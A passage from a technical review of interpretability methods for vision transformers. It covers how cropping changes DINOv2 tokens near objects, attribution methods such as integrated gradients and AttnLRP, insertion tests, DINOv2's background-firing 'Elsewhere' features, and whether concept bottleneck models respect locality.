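s(p) = 1 − cos[f(p | image), f(p | crop)]

where f is the patch's token, computed once from the full image and once from the crop. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so s is zero if the direction has not changed. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and s is 0.04. Like the CDS, this measure ignores a uniform change in strength, since doubling every entry leaves the direction the same.

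In four DINOv2 models (small and base, each with and without registers), Kumar and Jain then compared background patches 4 to 16 pixels from an object with those at least 64 pixels away. Cropping affected the nearby patches more in all four models. In the small model without registers, the contrast peaked at block 6, where the average instability was 0.310 near objects and 0.228 far from them, a ratio of 1.36. The peak ratios in the other models ranged from 1.32 to 1.67. By the last block, the contrast had shrunk in every model, and in the two without registers it had reversed.

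This looks like evidence that tokens in the background depend on the objects beside them, and several controls on the small model without registers seemed to support it:

- When Kumar and Jain compared near and far patches at the same position *within the crop*, the nearby ones still changed more.
- When they shifted the object outlines so that these no longer matched the objects, the ratio at block 5 fell from 1.35 to 0.91.
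- Untrained networks showed no such contrast, although their tokens hardly responded to cropping at all.

None of these controls fixed the patch's position in the *original image*. Objects in this dataset tend to be near the centre, so the background beside them is more central than the rest of the background. If central patches change more under cropping for any reason, a halo will appear around objects even if the objects have no effect.

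Suppose, for example, that cropping changes every central patch by 0.30 and every outer patch by 0.20, whether or not an object is nearby.

| | Central patches | Outer patches | Average instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near an object | 80% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Far from objects | 20% | 80% | 0.22 |

The ratio is 0.28/0.22, or 1.27, even though objects have no effect here. Comparing central patches only with central ones, and outer with outer, gives a ratio of exactly 1. Shifting the outlines would not have exposed the error, because moving them away from the centre also removes the false halo.

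Kumar and Jain therefore compared near and far patches at the same position in the original image, pooling all 900 photographs. These are the results for block 5:

| DINOv2 model | Ratio at the same position in the crop | Ratio at the same position in the image | Image positions where near exceeds far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.30 | 1.00 | 49% |
| Base | 1.27 | 1.01 | 55% |
| Small, with registers | 1.42 | 1.08 | 88% |
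| Base, with registers | 1.46 | 1.20 | 99% |

In the models without registers, the halo disappears, so position alone can account for it, although objects could still have an effect too small to detect. In the models with registers, a smaller halo remains and is very consistent across positions. In the base model, background 4 to 8 pixels from an object changed more than other background at the same position, by 27 per cent of the model's average instability. The difference fell to 12 per cent at 8 to 16 pixels and was close to zero beyond that, so the effect reaches about one patch (14 pixels) from the object.

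Kumar and Jain acknowledge several limitations. A patch a few pixels from an object can contain a sliver of it, so the halo may partly come from tokens that show some of the object. Their control removes only the average effect of position. Cropping removes the object for some patches but not for others. They tested one crop size, two model sizes and one dataset in which most objects are central, and they did not repeat the earlier controls after discovering the problem with position. They recommend removing objects and replacing backgrounds as the next step.

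Kumar and Jain suggest that registers make a difference because outlier tokens in the standard models change so much under cropping that they hide the smaller effect of objects, but they have not tested this. Both Darcet and Baxevanakis found no clear outliers in DINOv2 models of these sizes, which counts against the explanation. But Ro and colleagues set a norm threshold for outliers in the base model, one layer before the output, and found that the tokens above it were very unstable. One could test the explanation by leaving out the highest-norm tokens at each block and seeing whether a halo appears in the standard models.

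They also examined how an object might affect the background. For each background token, they measured how much cropping changed the information that attention brought in from the object. Adding this to a regression that already included position, distance and token norms explained about 22 per cent more of the variation in instability. This figure is probably too high, because they picked the best of 36 combinations of layers and calculated one of the added variables partly from the change they were trying to explain. In the register model, the best attention block came after the tokens it was supposed to affect. A proper causal test would block attention from the background to the object and measure whether the halo shrinks.

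### Separating position from surroundings for one feature

Kumar and Jain compared whole tokens, so we cannot use their halo to identify which features depend on nearby objects. To test a single feature, one should record its score before thresholding at the same physical patch in both the full image and the crop.

In a model with learned position embeddings, researchers can change a patch's surroundings without changing its position. In their occlusion experiments, Jain, Salman and colleagues deleted tokens after adding the position embeddings, and the same approach works here. Deleting every token outside the crop removes the surroundings, while the tokens inside keep their original position embeddings. A second run gives those tokens the position embeddings they would have had in an ordinary crop. The scores below are invented.

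| Patches the model processes | Position embeddings | Feature's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Original | 10.0 |
| Only those in the crop | Original | 9.4 |
| Only those in the crop | Those of an ordinary crop | 6.0 |

An ordinary crop would overstate how much the feature depends on context, because only 0.6 of the 4.0 drop would come from losing the surroundings. The other 3.4 would come from the patch's new position. Deleting tokens can also disturb the model by changing how it distributes attention, so the run with original embeddings needs a control that deletes the same number of randomly chosen tokens but keeps the feature's own patch.

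This separation does not work as well in rotary models. Deleting the outer tokens preserves the distances between the remaining ones, but it also creates a new border, from which the model can derive new positions. For these models, it is better to keep the image borders fixed and replace the background or a neighbouring object without moving the feature's own patch.

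## Tracing an activation back to the image regions that caused it

The tests so far all change the image and record how the feature responds. The experimenter has to choose what to cover, replace or crop away, and may miss something the feature depends on. *Attribution* methods instead start from an activation and assign each region of the image a share of the responsibility for it, which can reveal evidence the experimenter didn't suspect.

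### Explaining one feature at one position

Researchers developed most attribution methods to explain class scores, such as the number a classifier computes for "dog". But the methods only need a single number that the network computes from the image, and an SAE feature's value at one grid position is such a number. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the image and find the position p where the feature's activation map peaks.
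2. Take the feature's score z at p.
3. Work backwards from z through the SAE's encoder and the model's layers to the pixels.
4. Combine the results for the pixels in each patch into one value.

This gives an *attribution map* with one value per patch. The activation map shows where the feature fires, and the attribution map shows which patches contributed to its firing at p. A feature active at 40 positions in an image has one activation map but 40 attribution maps.

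### Four ways to divide an activation among patches

The simplest method uses the *gradient* ∂z/∂x_i, which measures how much z would change if the pixel value x_i changed slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can fail, using the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would fall to 0 if x were 0. Similarly, when an image contains more than enough evidence to activate a feature fully, the gradient can be zero at the pixels that caused the activation.

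Their own method, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, to the real image x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and zero along the second half, so the integral is 0.5. The attribution to x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole output. The attributions always add up to z(x) − z(x′), the difference between the feature's score on the real image and on the baseline.

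*KernelSHAP* estimates a Shapley value for each patch. When patches are added to a blank image one at a time, the amount each one raises the score depends on the order. A patch's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. With 256 patches, there are too many possible orders to try them all, so KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of partly covered images and fits a weighted linear model to the results, with one coefficient per patch as its estimated Shapley value.

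*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the feature's score and passes it back one layer at a time. If two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to a unit that has a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1. In general,

R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj] R_j

where x_i is an input, w_ij is its weight to unit j, and R_j is the relevance of that unit. (Implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The total should stay the same from layer to layer.

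Attention complicates this tracing because it multiplies the attention weights A by the values V, and both depend on the image. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends relevance propagation to handle this product. Its rule splits the relevance equally between A and V, then passes A's half back to the queries and keys that produced the weights. If a token on the floor takes information from an object across the room, the object receives relevance for its content, and both places can receive relevance for the attention weight between them.

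| Method | Cost of one map | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One backward pass | Can be zero where the score has levelled off |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Depends on the baseline image |
| KernelSHAP | Many runs on partly covered images | Many of these images look like nothing in the training data |
| AttnLRP | About one backward pass | Depends on the rules for dividing relevance |

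These methods can disagree even when each works as intended. Suppose a feature needs two objects, and its score is min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ = 1 is the evidence for the first object and x₂ = 3 is the evidence for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare methods. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first object, while Shapley values assign half to each. Removing either object would bring the score to zero, but neither map shows this.

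The same problem affects the hotspot's share. In the "needs both" case from the first section, the hotspot alone produced 3, the surround alone produced 1, and together they produced 10. The hotspot contributes 3 if it is added first and 9 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. An attribution map would therefore give the hotspot 60 per cent of the credit, although a crop of the hotspot would reproduce only 30 per cent of the activation. Attribution has to split the effect of the interaction between the two regions, so the map doesn't show that they interacted.

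### How far to trust relevance propagation

AttnLRP is fast and did best in the main study of vision features. However, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) finds that its results can depend on the order in which a network multiplies numbers. For example, a network can compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4 or as 2 × (3 × 4). If the relevance is split equally at each multiplication, the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 in the first case and 12, 6 and 6 in the second, even though the function is the same.

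They also compared several methods with *leave-one-out*, an occlusion test that removes one input at a time. On two text-classification tasks, the correlations with leave-one-out were 0.22 and 0.25 for AttnLRP, and −0.05 and 0.00 for integrated gradients. An older variant, CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as fixed and gives all the relevance to the values, reached 0.52 and 0.26.

These correlations are low, but leave-one-out isn't a perfect standard. In the bicycle example, it would give each wheel almost no credit because the other wheel was enough to activate the feature. The study by You and colleagues also removed many words in sequence to test how well each method's ranking separated important words from unimportant ones. On one task, AttnLRP scored 6.36 and leave-one-out scored only 3.14. The experiments concern class scores in a language model, so they don't show how accurate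 AttnLRP is for a feature in a vision model.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method worked reliably on every family of vision transformer. In models that restrict attention to windows or shrink the grid in stages, the relevance could fall to zero or grow several times larger as it was passed back through the network. The maps still looked convincing because a map has a highest point whatever its total. Anyone using relevance propagation should therefore compare the map's total with the score it is meant to explain.

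Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting LRP* that, even in plain transformers, existing layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) methods overlook the position encoding, so the relevance they assign to the input doesn't add up to the output being explained. This matters most for position detectors, because a method that credits only the contents of patches can't explain their activations correctly.

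### From CLIP's features back to the image

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han and colleagues applied attribution to SAE features and called the method Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). They trained a separate SAE on each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, using 500 million image patches from ImageNet. For a given feature and image, they traced the activation back to the input patches. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field. That term usually refers to an average, but their map describes one activation in one image.

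The "Despair" feature from the first section shows why they traced activations back to the image regions that caused them. Its activation peaked on bare floor, but the attribution map highlighted the spilled pills. Han and colleagues report that the feature also requires a frowning face.

To check the maps on a larger scale, they used an *insertion test*. They started with a blank image, added patches from the photograph in order of importance, and recorded how quickly the feature's activation returned. They compared ranking the patches by attribution with ranking them by the feature's activation at each patch. Researchers implicitly use the second ranking when they name a feature from its hotspots.

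An invented example with four patches shows how the scoring works. The full activation is 10.

| Patches added | Activation, attribution order | Activation, activation order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Average as a share of 10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Both orders end with the complete photograph, so only the speed of recovery differs. The average in the last row approximates the area under the insertion curve, which Han and colleagues used as their summary measure. Across the layers, attribution order recovered the activation faster than activation order did, and AttnLRP did best of the four attribution methods. Attribution also helped a little with features whose evidence was at the hotspot.

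This is good evidence that activation maps are a poor guide to which patches matter, but activation order is a weak baseline. For a feature like "Despair", it adds pieces of floor first. A stronger baseline would add patches in order of distance from the peak, since this is equivalent to enlarging a crop around the peak. If attribution order clearly beat that too, the crop would have to be missing something important. Ranking patches by their drops in an occlusion test would also show whether attribution finds anything that occlusion misses.

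### What the blank canvas does to the test

The insertion test mostly uses strange images, such as a few patches on a blank field. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects class scores. On a ResNet-50, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the model's normal data. In the corresponding test that removes patches from a photograph, 80 per cent of the score came from fairly normal images, but the ranking of attribution methods depended on what replaced the removed patches.

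Insertion gave more stable rankings. Picard and colleagues suspect this is because insertion gives a high score to any method that quickly makes the image look normal again. A method that ranks large, recognisable objects first might then score well for many features, even if those objects don't cause the features to fire.

One could check for this by also recording an unrelated feature, such as one for windows, during the same insertion. If the patches chosen for "Despair" bring back "Despair" faster than the windows feature, the ranking is specific to "Despair". If both return at the same rate, the patches may just be restoring a normal picture.

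The fill can also favour a particular attribution method. Picard and colleagues proved that for a linear model, integrated gradients gives an optimal ranking when the fill is zero, while the plain gradient does when the fill is uniform noise. Deep networks are not linear, but this is still a reason to repeat an insertion test with more than one fill before concluding that one method is better than another.

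### How many features fire away from their evidence

Han and colleagues also looked through the first 100 features in each layer by hand and flagged as non-local those whose most active patches didn't match their attribution maps. They found few before layer 9, and all of those fired only on the class token. The number rose sharply in later layers and peaked at layer 22, where about 14 per cent of the features were non-local.

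The trend with depth is plausible, since each attention layer lets tokens take in more information from other tokens. The 14 per cent figure is much less certain. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 22 per cent. The sample may also be atypical. Han and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs, and in the common version of these, the first features are trained to reconstruct the activations without the rest, so they tend to represent broader concepts than later ones.

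The labelling is also subjective, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. They give no minimum distance between the peak and the evidence, and no measure of how often two people would agree. In the follow-up paper, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), Kim and colleagues evaluate explanations of class scores by dividing the positive attribution inside an object's outline by the total positive attribution. Replacing the outline with a window around the hotspot would give each feature a score, and scores for several window sizes would show how far from the hotspot its evidence tends to be.

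Such a score would also catch features that the hand count could miss. For example, Han and colleagues describe a "roaring face" feature that needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Its activation can peak on the face, close to all of this evidence, so the feature may look local even though a tight crop of the mouth would be misleading.

The figure is close to the 15 per cent of features in CLIP-L/14 that Ro and colleagues found unstable when they shifted the frame. This might be a coincidence, because the two groups used different SAEs and different criteria. But outlier tokens could be involved in both, since the "Despair" peak was on the kind of plain background where such tokens tend to appear. Moving the outlier to another patch, as Jiang and colleagues did, would show whether the peak follows it.

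No one seems to have independently replicated the count as of December 2026. Kim and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the original study, repeat that non-local features are rare in early layers and more common in later ones, but don't repeat the percentages.

### Whether to call the result causal

The follow-up paper renamed the method from *Causal* Feature Explanation to *Concept-Anchored* Feature Explanation. It describes the maps as "attributional evidence" and the insertion test as a proxy, and it explicitly does not claim to formally identify causes. This seems right, because an attribution map divides up one activation according to a rule, whereas a causal claim is about what the activation would have been if the image had been different.

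One feature in layer 22 fires at seemingly arbitrary places, but its attribution maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim and colleagues label it "Three". That is a reasonable guess, but people can find a theme in a set of attribution maps just as they can in a set of crops. Removing one of the round objects or adding a fourth would test the label directly.

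A map that highlights both the pills and the face doesn't show that "Despair" needs both. The map might look much the same if either one were enough. Removing each separately would tell these cases apart.

Another reason for caution is that AttnLRP produces many numbers per patch, which can be positive or negative and must be combined into one score. Kim and colleagues show that how they are combined can reverse a ranking. Suppose one patch contributes (1, −1) and another contributes (0.4, 0.4). Adding each patch's numbers gives 0 and 0.8, so the second patch ranks higher, but adding their absolute values gives 2 and 0.8, so the first does. When Kim and colleagues need one score per patch in a ViT, they use the length of the vector, which also ranks the first patch higher (1.41 against 0.57). Because a length is never negative, a patch that suppresses the feature can look just like one that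 supports it.

*SAP-ViT* (2026) presents a transformer for medical images that traces the evidence in its output patches back to input patches. The paper describes the result as an approximate association, not a guaranteed recovery of causes.

Another approach is to build a network whose activations are easier to divide among the input pixels. *FaCT* (2025) combines an SAE without offsets with a network made of "B-cos" layers. For any one image, each layer acts as a linear map, so a concept's activation is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels. This removes the need for approximate rules to divide relevance. But the weights depend on the image, so deleting a pixel can change the weights on all the others. The sum therefore doesn't predict what the activation would be if part of the image were missing.

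Attribution is most useful for choosing which regions to test. It can point to pills that nobody would have thought to check, and covering them or swapping them for other objects can then show whether they affect the activation.

### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

An even more misleading kind of activation map appears in DINOv2. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the base-sized model with registers, allowing about eight active features per token. They ranked the features by their contribution to each class in a linear classifier. For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important features was what they call an "Elsewhere" concept, which fired across much of the image but not on the object itself.

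Someone looking at the activation map would call such a feature a background detector. To find out what it depends on, Fel and colleagues used RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and measures the feature each time. The importance of pixel i is

Γ_i = E[f(x ⊙ m) | m_i = 1]

where m is a random mask, x ⊙ m is the masked image, and f is the feature's activation. In words, it is the feature's average activation over the masks that leave pixel i visible. Each map took 8,000 runs of the model.

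Suppose a feature activates at 10 whenever a rabbit is visible and at 0 otherwise, and half the masks leave the rabbit visible. Pixels on the rabbit score 10. Pixels in the background score 5, because the rabbit is visible in half the masks that show them. The difference in score between regions is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

In the published examples, which show a rabbit, a fox and a cat, the activation map covers the surroundings and leaves out the animal, while the RISE map is strongest on the animal. Fel and colleagues summarise the feature's meaning as "not the object, but the object exists". They suggest that the feature helps classification because the classifier averages over all the patch tokens, so evidence spread across the background remains available when part of the object is hidden.

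The contrast between the maps is strong evidence that, in these images, where the feature activates is a poor guide to what causes it. Fel and colleagues write that the pattern occurs across a wide range of classes, but how often it happens is unclear because they don't count the classes or the Elsewhere features. The 32,000 figure is the number of features in the whole dictionary.

They also state that these features vanish when the object is removed. The appendix bases this on the RISE masks, which support only the weaker claim that the object is the most important region. Its pixels could score highest even if the feature kept a third of its activation without them. The random masks also cover parts of the background where the feature fires. Replacing the object while leaving the background unchanged would be a better test.

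Competition between SAE features may be a simpler explanation for the "not the object" half of the interpretation. The SAE limits how many features can be active, so on the rabbit itself, features for fur and ears may displace a general "rabbit in this image" feature. This would leave a gap in the activation map without requiring DINOv2 to represent a negation. Competition would be the more likely explanation if the general feature also scored high on the rabbit before the SAE discarded weaker features.

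*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) used a different method to extract concepts from a vision transformer and found a milder version of the problem. The concepts could reconstruct the model's representation, but their maps were diffuse and looked more like whole-image heatmaps than maps of parts.

### Features with no place in the image

Some of DINOv2's features never fire on an image patch. Fel and colleagues averaged each feature's activation at each of the model's 261 token positions (256 patches, four registers and the class token) over 1.4 million images. Hundreds of features fired only on registers, and one fired only on the class token. This evidence is a count over a large dataset, unlike the evidence for Elsewhere features.

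Interpretations of the register-only features again rest on examples. The features that Fel and colleagues present respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting, lens effects and artistic style. The register features that Varma and colleagues found more often seemed to represent objects. The two results may be compatible, because Fel and colleagues selected features that fire *only* on registers, which would exclude any object feature that also fires on patches.

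Setting features to zero can't establish what they represent. When Varma and colleagues did this to the five most active register features, the similarity between the model's original and altered representations fell by 48 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the five least active. They conclude that the damage depends mainly on how much the intervention disrupts the registers, not on which concepts it removes.

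A register-only feature has no hotspot to crop. Attribution still works, since a register's activation is a number like any other, but for a motion-blur feature the map would probably cover the whole photograph. Changing an image property is more informative than removing a region. Fel and colleagues did this for the 100 features most relevant to judging depth, using edits such as blurring, warping and suppressing shadows, and found groups of features that responded to different edits. To test a suspected motion-blur feature, one could blur a sharp photograph in several steps and see whether the activation rises with each step.

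## What this means for explaining a model's behaviour

People usually name features to explain a model's behaviour, such as why it called a photograph "rabbit", so misreading a hotspot leads to a false explanation. For example, the "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 fire on an animal's surroundings but seem to depend on the animal itself. Someone who saw only the activation map might name such a feature "grass" and report that the model recognises rabbits partly by the grass around them. They might then collect photographs of rabbits on carpets to train this dependence away, although the grass may never have activated the feature.

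### Heatmaps on the background

CLIP often produces maps that could lead a reader to make this mistake and conclude that it recognises objects by their backgrounds. The most direct heatmap compares the vector for each image patch with the vector for a caption, and shows the most similar patches as brightest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* that the background tends to be brighter than the object in the caption. This happened in both CNN and transformer versions of CLIP, and with gradient-based heatmaps too.

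They traced the problem to self-attention, which was linking tokens to regions with different content. They computed the attention weights from the values V instead of the queries Q and keys K:

softmax(s · V Vᵀ) V in place of softmax(s · Q Kᵀ) V

where s is a scaling factor. Each token then drew mainly on tokens similar to itself. Together with some other changes, and without any retraining, this moved the heatmaps onto the objects. They also found that an empty caption produced much the same scattered bright spots as a real one, so those spots say little about the object in the caption. An earlier study, *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022), blamed a different step, the pooling that combines the patches into one vector.

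Neither study shows how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. The original heatmap shows where caption-like information ends up, and the repaired one reflects an altered computation. To measure that reliance, one has to change the background and see whether the model's answer changes, as ImageNet-9 does.

The way researchers scale these maps adds to the confusion because it can exaggerate small differences. Li, Wang and colleagues, like many others, rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the lowest similarity is 0.200, on the dog, and the highest is 0.210, on the sky, the rescaled map shows the dog at 0 and the sky at 1, although the original values differ by only 5 per cent.

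The background may have affected a model's output even when the heatmap covers only a bird, because the bird's tokens can carry information about the background, as they did in the Waterbirds classifiers of Aniraj and colleagues.

### What a feature description should contain

A label like "grass" leaves out most of the information needed to avoid these mistakes. The table uses invented entries to show a fuller description of a feature like Hernandez and colleagues' neuron for grass near animals.

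| What to state | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Where the feature fires | On short grass, usually close to an animal | Activation maps |
| What must be present | Both grass at the hotspot and an animal in view; either alone gives less than a fifth of the activation | Crops and occlusion |
| What context changes it | Sheep, cows and dogs raise it; a car of the same size does not; the type of landscape hardly matters | Object and background swaps |
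| Which images the tests used | 200 ImageNet photographs from across the range of activations; no drawings or night scenes | A record of the sample |

The last row can change the label, though it is easy to leave out. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to pictures of Brazil, including its flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then looked for a similar feature in DINOv2 and found one that fired on their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. "Brazil" would have seemed a reasonable name if they had checked only the Brazilian pictures.

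A neuron's strongest activations are also an unrepresentative sample of its behaviour. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that a neuron's highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that produce weaker activations are often very different, and the images that activate the neuron most don't reliably predict them. A description based on those top images should therefore state that it covers only them.

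A language model can't take context into account when describing a feature if it never sees that context. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model describes features from captions of isolated patches. One feature, from a dataset of bird photographs, has an activation of 6 on a patch of sky and on a leaf, 5 on grass, and 3 on a wing and on feathers. It might respond to several unrelated things, or to whatever surrounds a bird. The captions can't show which, because none of them describes the rest of the photograph.

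Showing the location *as well as* the whole image seems to work better than either alone. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gave a language model whole images with their accompanying text, with and without heatmaps on top. In early results, the heatmaps typically raised the descriptions' F1 score by about 0.2. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well a description separates new images that activate the feature from random ones.)

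### Whether explanations help people predict a change

If people understand what activates a feature, they should be able to predict how covering part of an image changes the activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with channels of InceptionV1, a CNN. Each trial used two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it reduced the activation least. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the channel more, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

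The study had five groups of 50 people. Four groups first saw nine reference images for the channel, and a control group saw none. One group's references were *feature visualisations*, synthetic images made by adjusting pixels until the channel responds as strongly as possible. The other three groups saw the photographs that activated the channel most, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch.

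| What the choice was based on | Correct |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 68% |
| Natural photographs, a mixture, or blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| A fixed rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| A fixed rule: cover the patch with less variation | 63% |

Feature visualisations helped, but no more than ordinary example photographs did. Together, the reference images raised scores by only 6 to 8 percentage points over seeing none, and a rule that ignores the channel achieved about half of that gain. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort or expertise can't explain much of the result.

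The blurred photographs are the closest thing in the study to hotspot crops, since only the most important patch was in focus. People who saw them did no better than people who saw the whole photographs. But this result doesn't tell us whether people can separate a hotspot from its context. The square that hides part of the image covers about 16 per cent of a 224-pixel image, enough to hide a dog's ear together with its eyes, and the researchers averaged each channel over all positions.

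Later studies have changed the task. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) asked people which of two crops would activate a unit more. The wrong crop did not activate the unit, but it was chosen so that the network represented both crops as about equally similar to a target image. People therefore could not succeed just by recognising the general kind of picture. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion task with 19 classes in three networks. A statistical model in which the type of visualisation had the same effect in every network fitted about as well as one in which the effect varied between networks, so there was no clear sign that different networks need different visualisations.

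People may also need to know what doesn't matter. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for an image classifier. Counterfactual explanations show a change that alters the classifier's answer, while "alterfactual" explanations show a change that leaves it the same. People who saw alterfactual explanations predicted the classifier's answers better than people who saw no explanations (by 0.79 standard deviations) or counterfactual ones (by 0.51). But they scored no better on a separate test of which features the classifier used. Although the study concerns a classifier's answers rather than individual features, it is a reason to include negative results in a description, such as "replacing the sheep with a cow makes no difference".

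People can find an explanation helpful without being able to use it to predict what a model will do. In *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025), 21 volunteers rated written explanations of a CNN's predictions. They agreed 65 per cent of the time that the account of a concept was useful for understanding the prediction, and 92 per cent of the time when they had already accepted the concept's name, location and presence in the image. The volunteers did not have to predict anything themselves, so a plausible but false account could have scored just as well.

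### Concept predictors that use the rest of the image

Some models produce their explanation as part of the computation. A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "red fruit" or "white tail", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. If it wrongly labels a picture "apple", we can check which concept prediction was wrong. But this check works only if the "red fruit" output depends on red fruit in the picture.

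Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether it does. They define a concept's *local region* as the smallest set of pixels from which one can fully predict the concept. Writing g_j(x) for the model's prediction of concept j in image x, between 0 and 1, they measure the change

|g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|

for different choices of the second image x′, and average it over the concepts:

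- *Locality leakage* is the largest change an adversary can cause by altering pixels anywhere outside the local region.
- *Locality intervention* is the largest change on switching to another image in the dataset in which concept j has the same true value.
- *Relevant masking* is the change when a mask covers concept j's own region.
- *Irrelevant masking* is the change when a mask covers the region of a different concept that does not overlap with it.

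A model that satisfies locality should score high on relevant masking and low on the other three. The table gives results for an artificial dataset of triangles and squares, CUB bird photographs (where the concepts are attributes such as wing colour), and COCO (where they are objects such as bowls).

| Dataset | Model | Leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Baseline CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
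| Shapes | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds | Baseline CBM | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | CEM | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | ProbCBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Baseline CBM | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

(CEM represents each concept by a vector, ProbCBM represents it by a probability distribution, and the label-free CBM does without human concept labels.)

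In the bird photographs, covering the relevant part changed the baseline's prediction by 0.113, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model could still predict a tail's colour when a mask hid it. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model infers the colour from the head and body. The masks were black, but masks in the dataset's average colour gave a similar pattern.

These figures show that the model doesn't need the tail, though it may still use it. As in the bicycle example, covering the tail changes little if the chest also indicates white. A picture of a white-chested bird with a black tail would be a better test.

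The leakage figures are even harder to interpret. The baseline on the shapes dataset has the worst possible leakage, 1.000, yet covering an unrelated shape moves its predictions by only 0.052. An adversary can find a pattern of pixels outside the concept's region that reverses the prediction, but ordinary changes there have little effect. The newer models have better leakage scores, but on the same shapes they respond almost as much to irrelevant masks as to relevant ones. The intervention measure has a different weakness. Two photographs of white-tailed birds differ in their tails as well as their surroundings, so a large change between them may come from the tails.

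#### Why correlated concepts cause trouble

Raman and colleagues also prove that a predictor can be accurate without looking at its concept at all. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has to guess another, say "white tail". It has s clues among the known concepts, such as "white chest". Each clue appears in at least a fraction β of images, and when it appears, it is wrong about the tail at most a fraction α of the time. Then some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error of at most

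α + (1 − β)^s

The guess fails either because a clue is misleading or because the image contains no clues. With ten clues that each appear in 30 per cent of images and are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the bound on the failure rate is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8 per cent. The second term assumes that the clues occur independently. If they always appeared in the same images, 70 per cent of images would have none.

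The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it. But it explains why high accuracy on a concept is poor evidence that the predictor detects that concept. If every red fruit in the training set is a cherry, "red fruit" and "round fruit" are interchangeable. More varied training data helped, as expected. When the training sets included half of the possible combinations of concepts, the intervention measure fell to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for both photographic datasets.

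### Whether using context is a fault

Raman and colleagues hold that a concept predictor should use only the concept's own region. They count the idea that a predictor can benefit from using other regions as one of the "misconceptions" about locality. They argue that pixels outside the region have no bearing on whether the concept is present, so a predictor that uses them relies on a correlation that may stop holding. Using those pixels also blurs the distinction between the concepts and the label. If a model infers the tail colour from the species, the tail colour can't explain why it chose that species. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view and uses the term "concept hallucination" for cases where a model infers a concept from context instead of detecting it.

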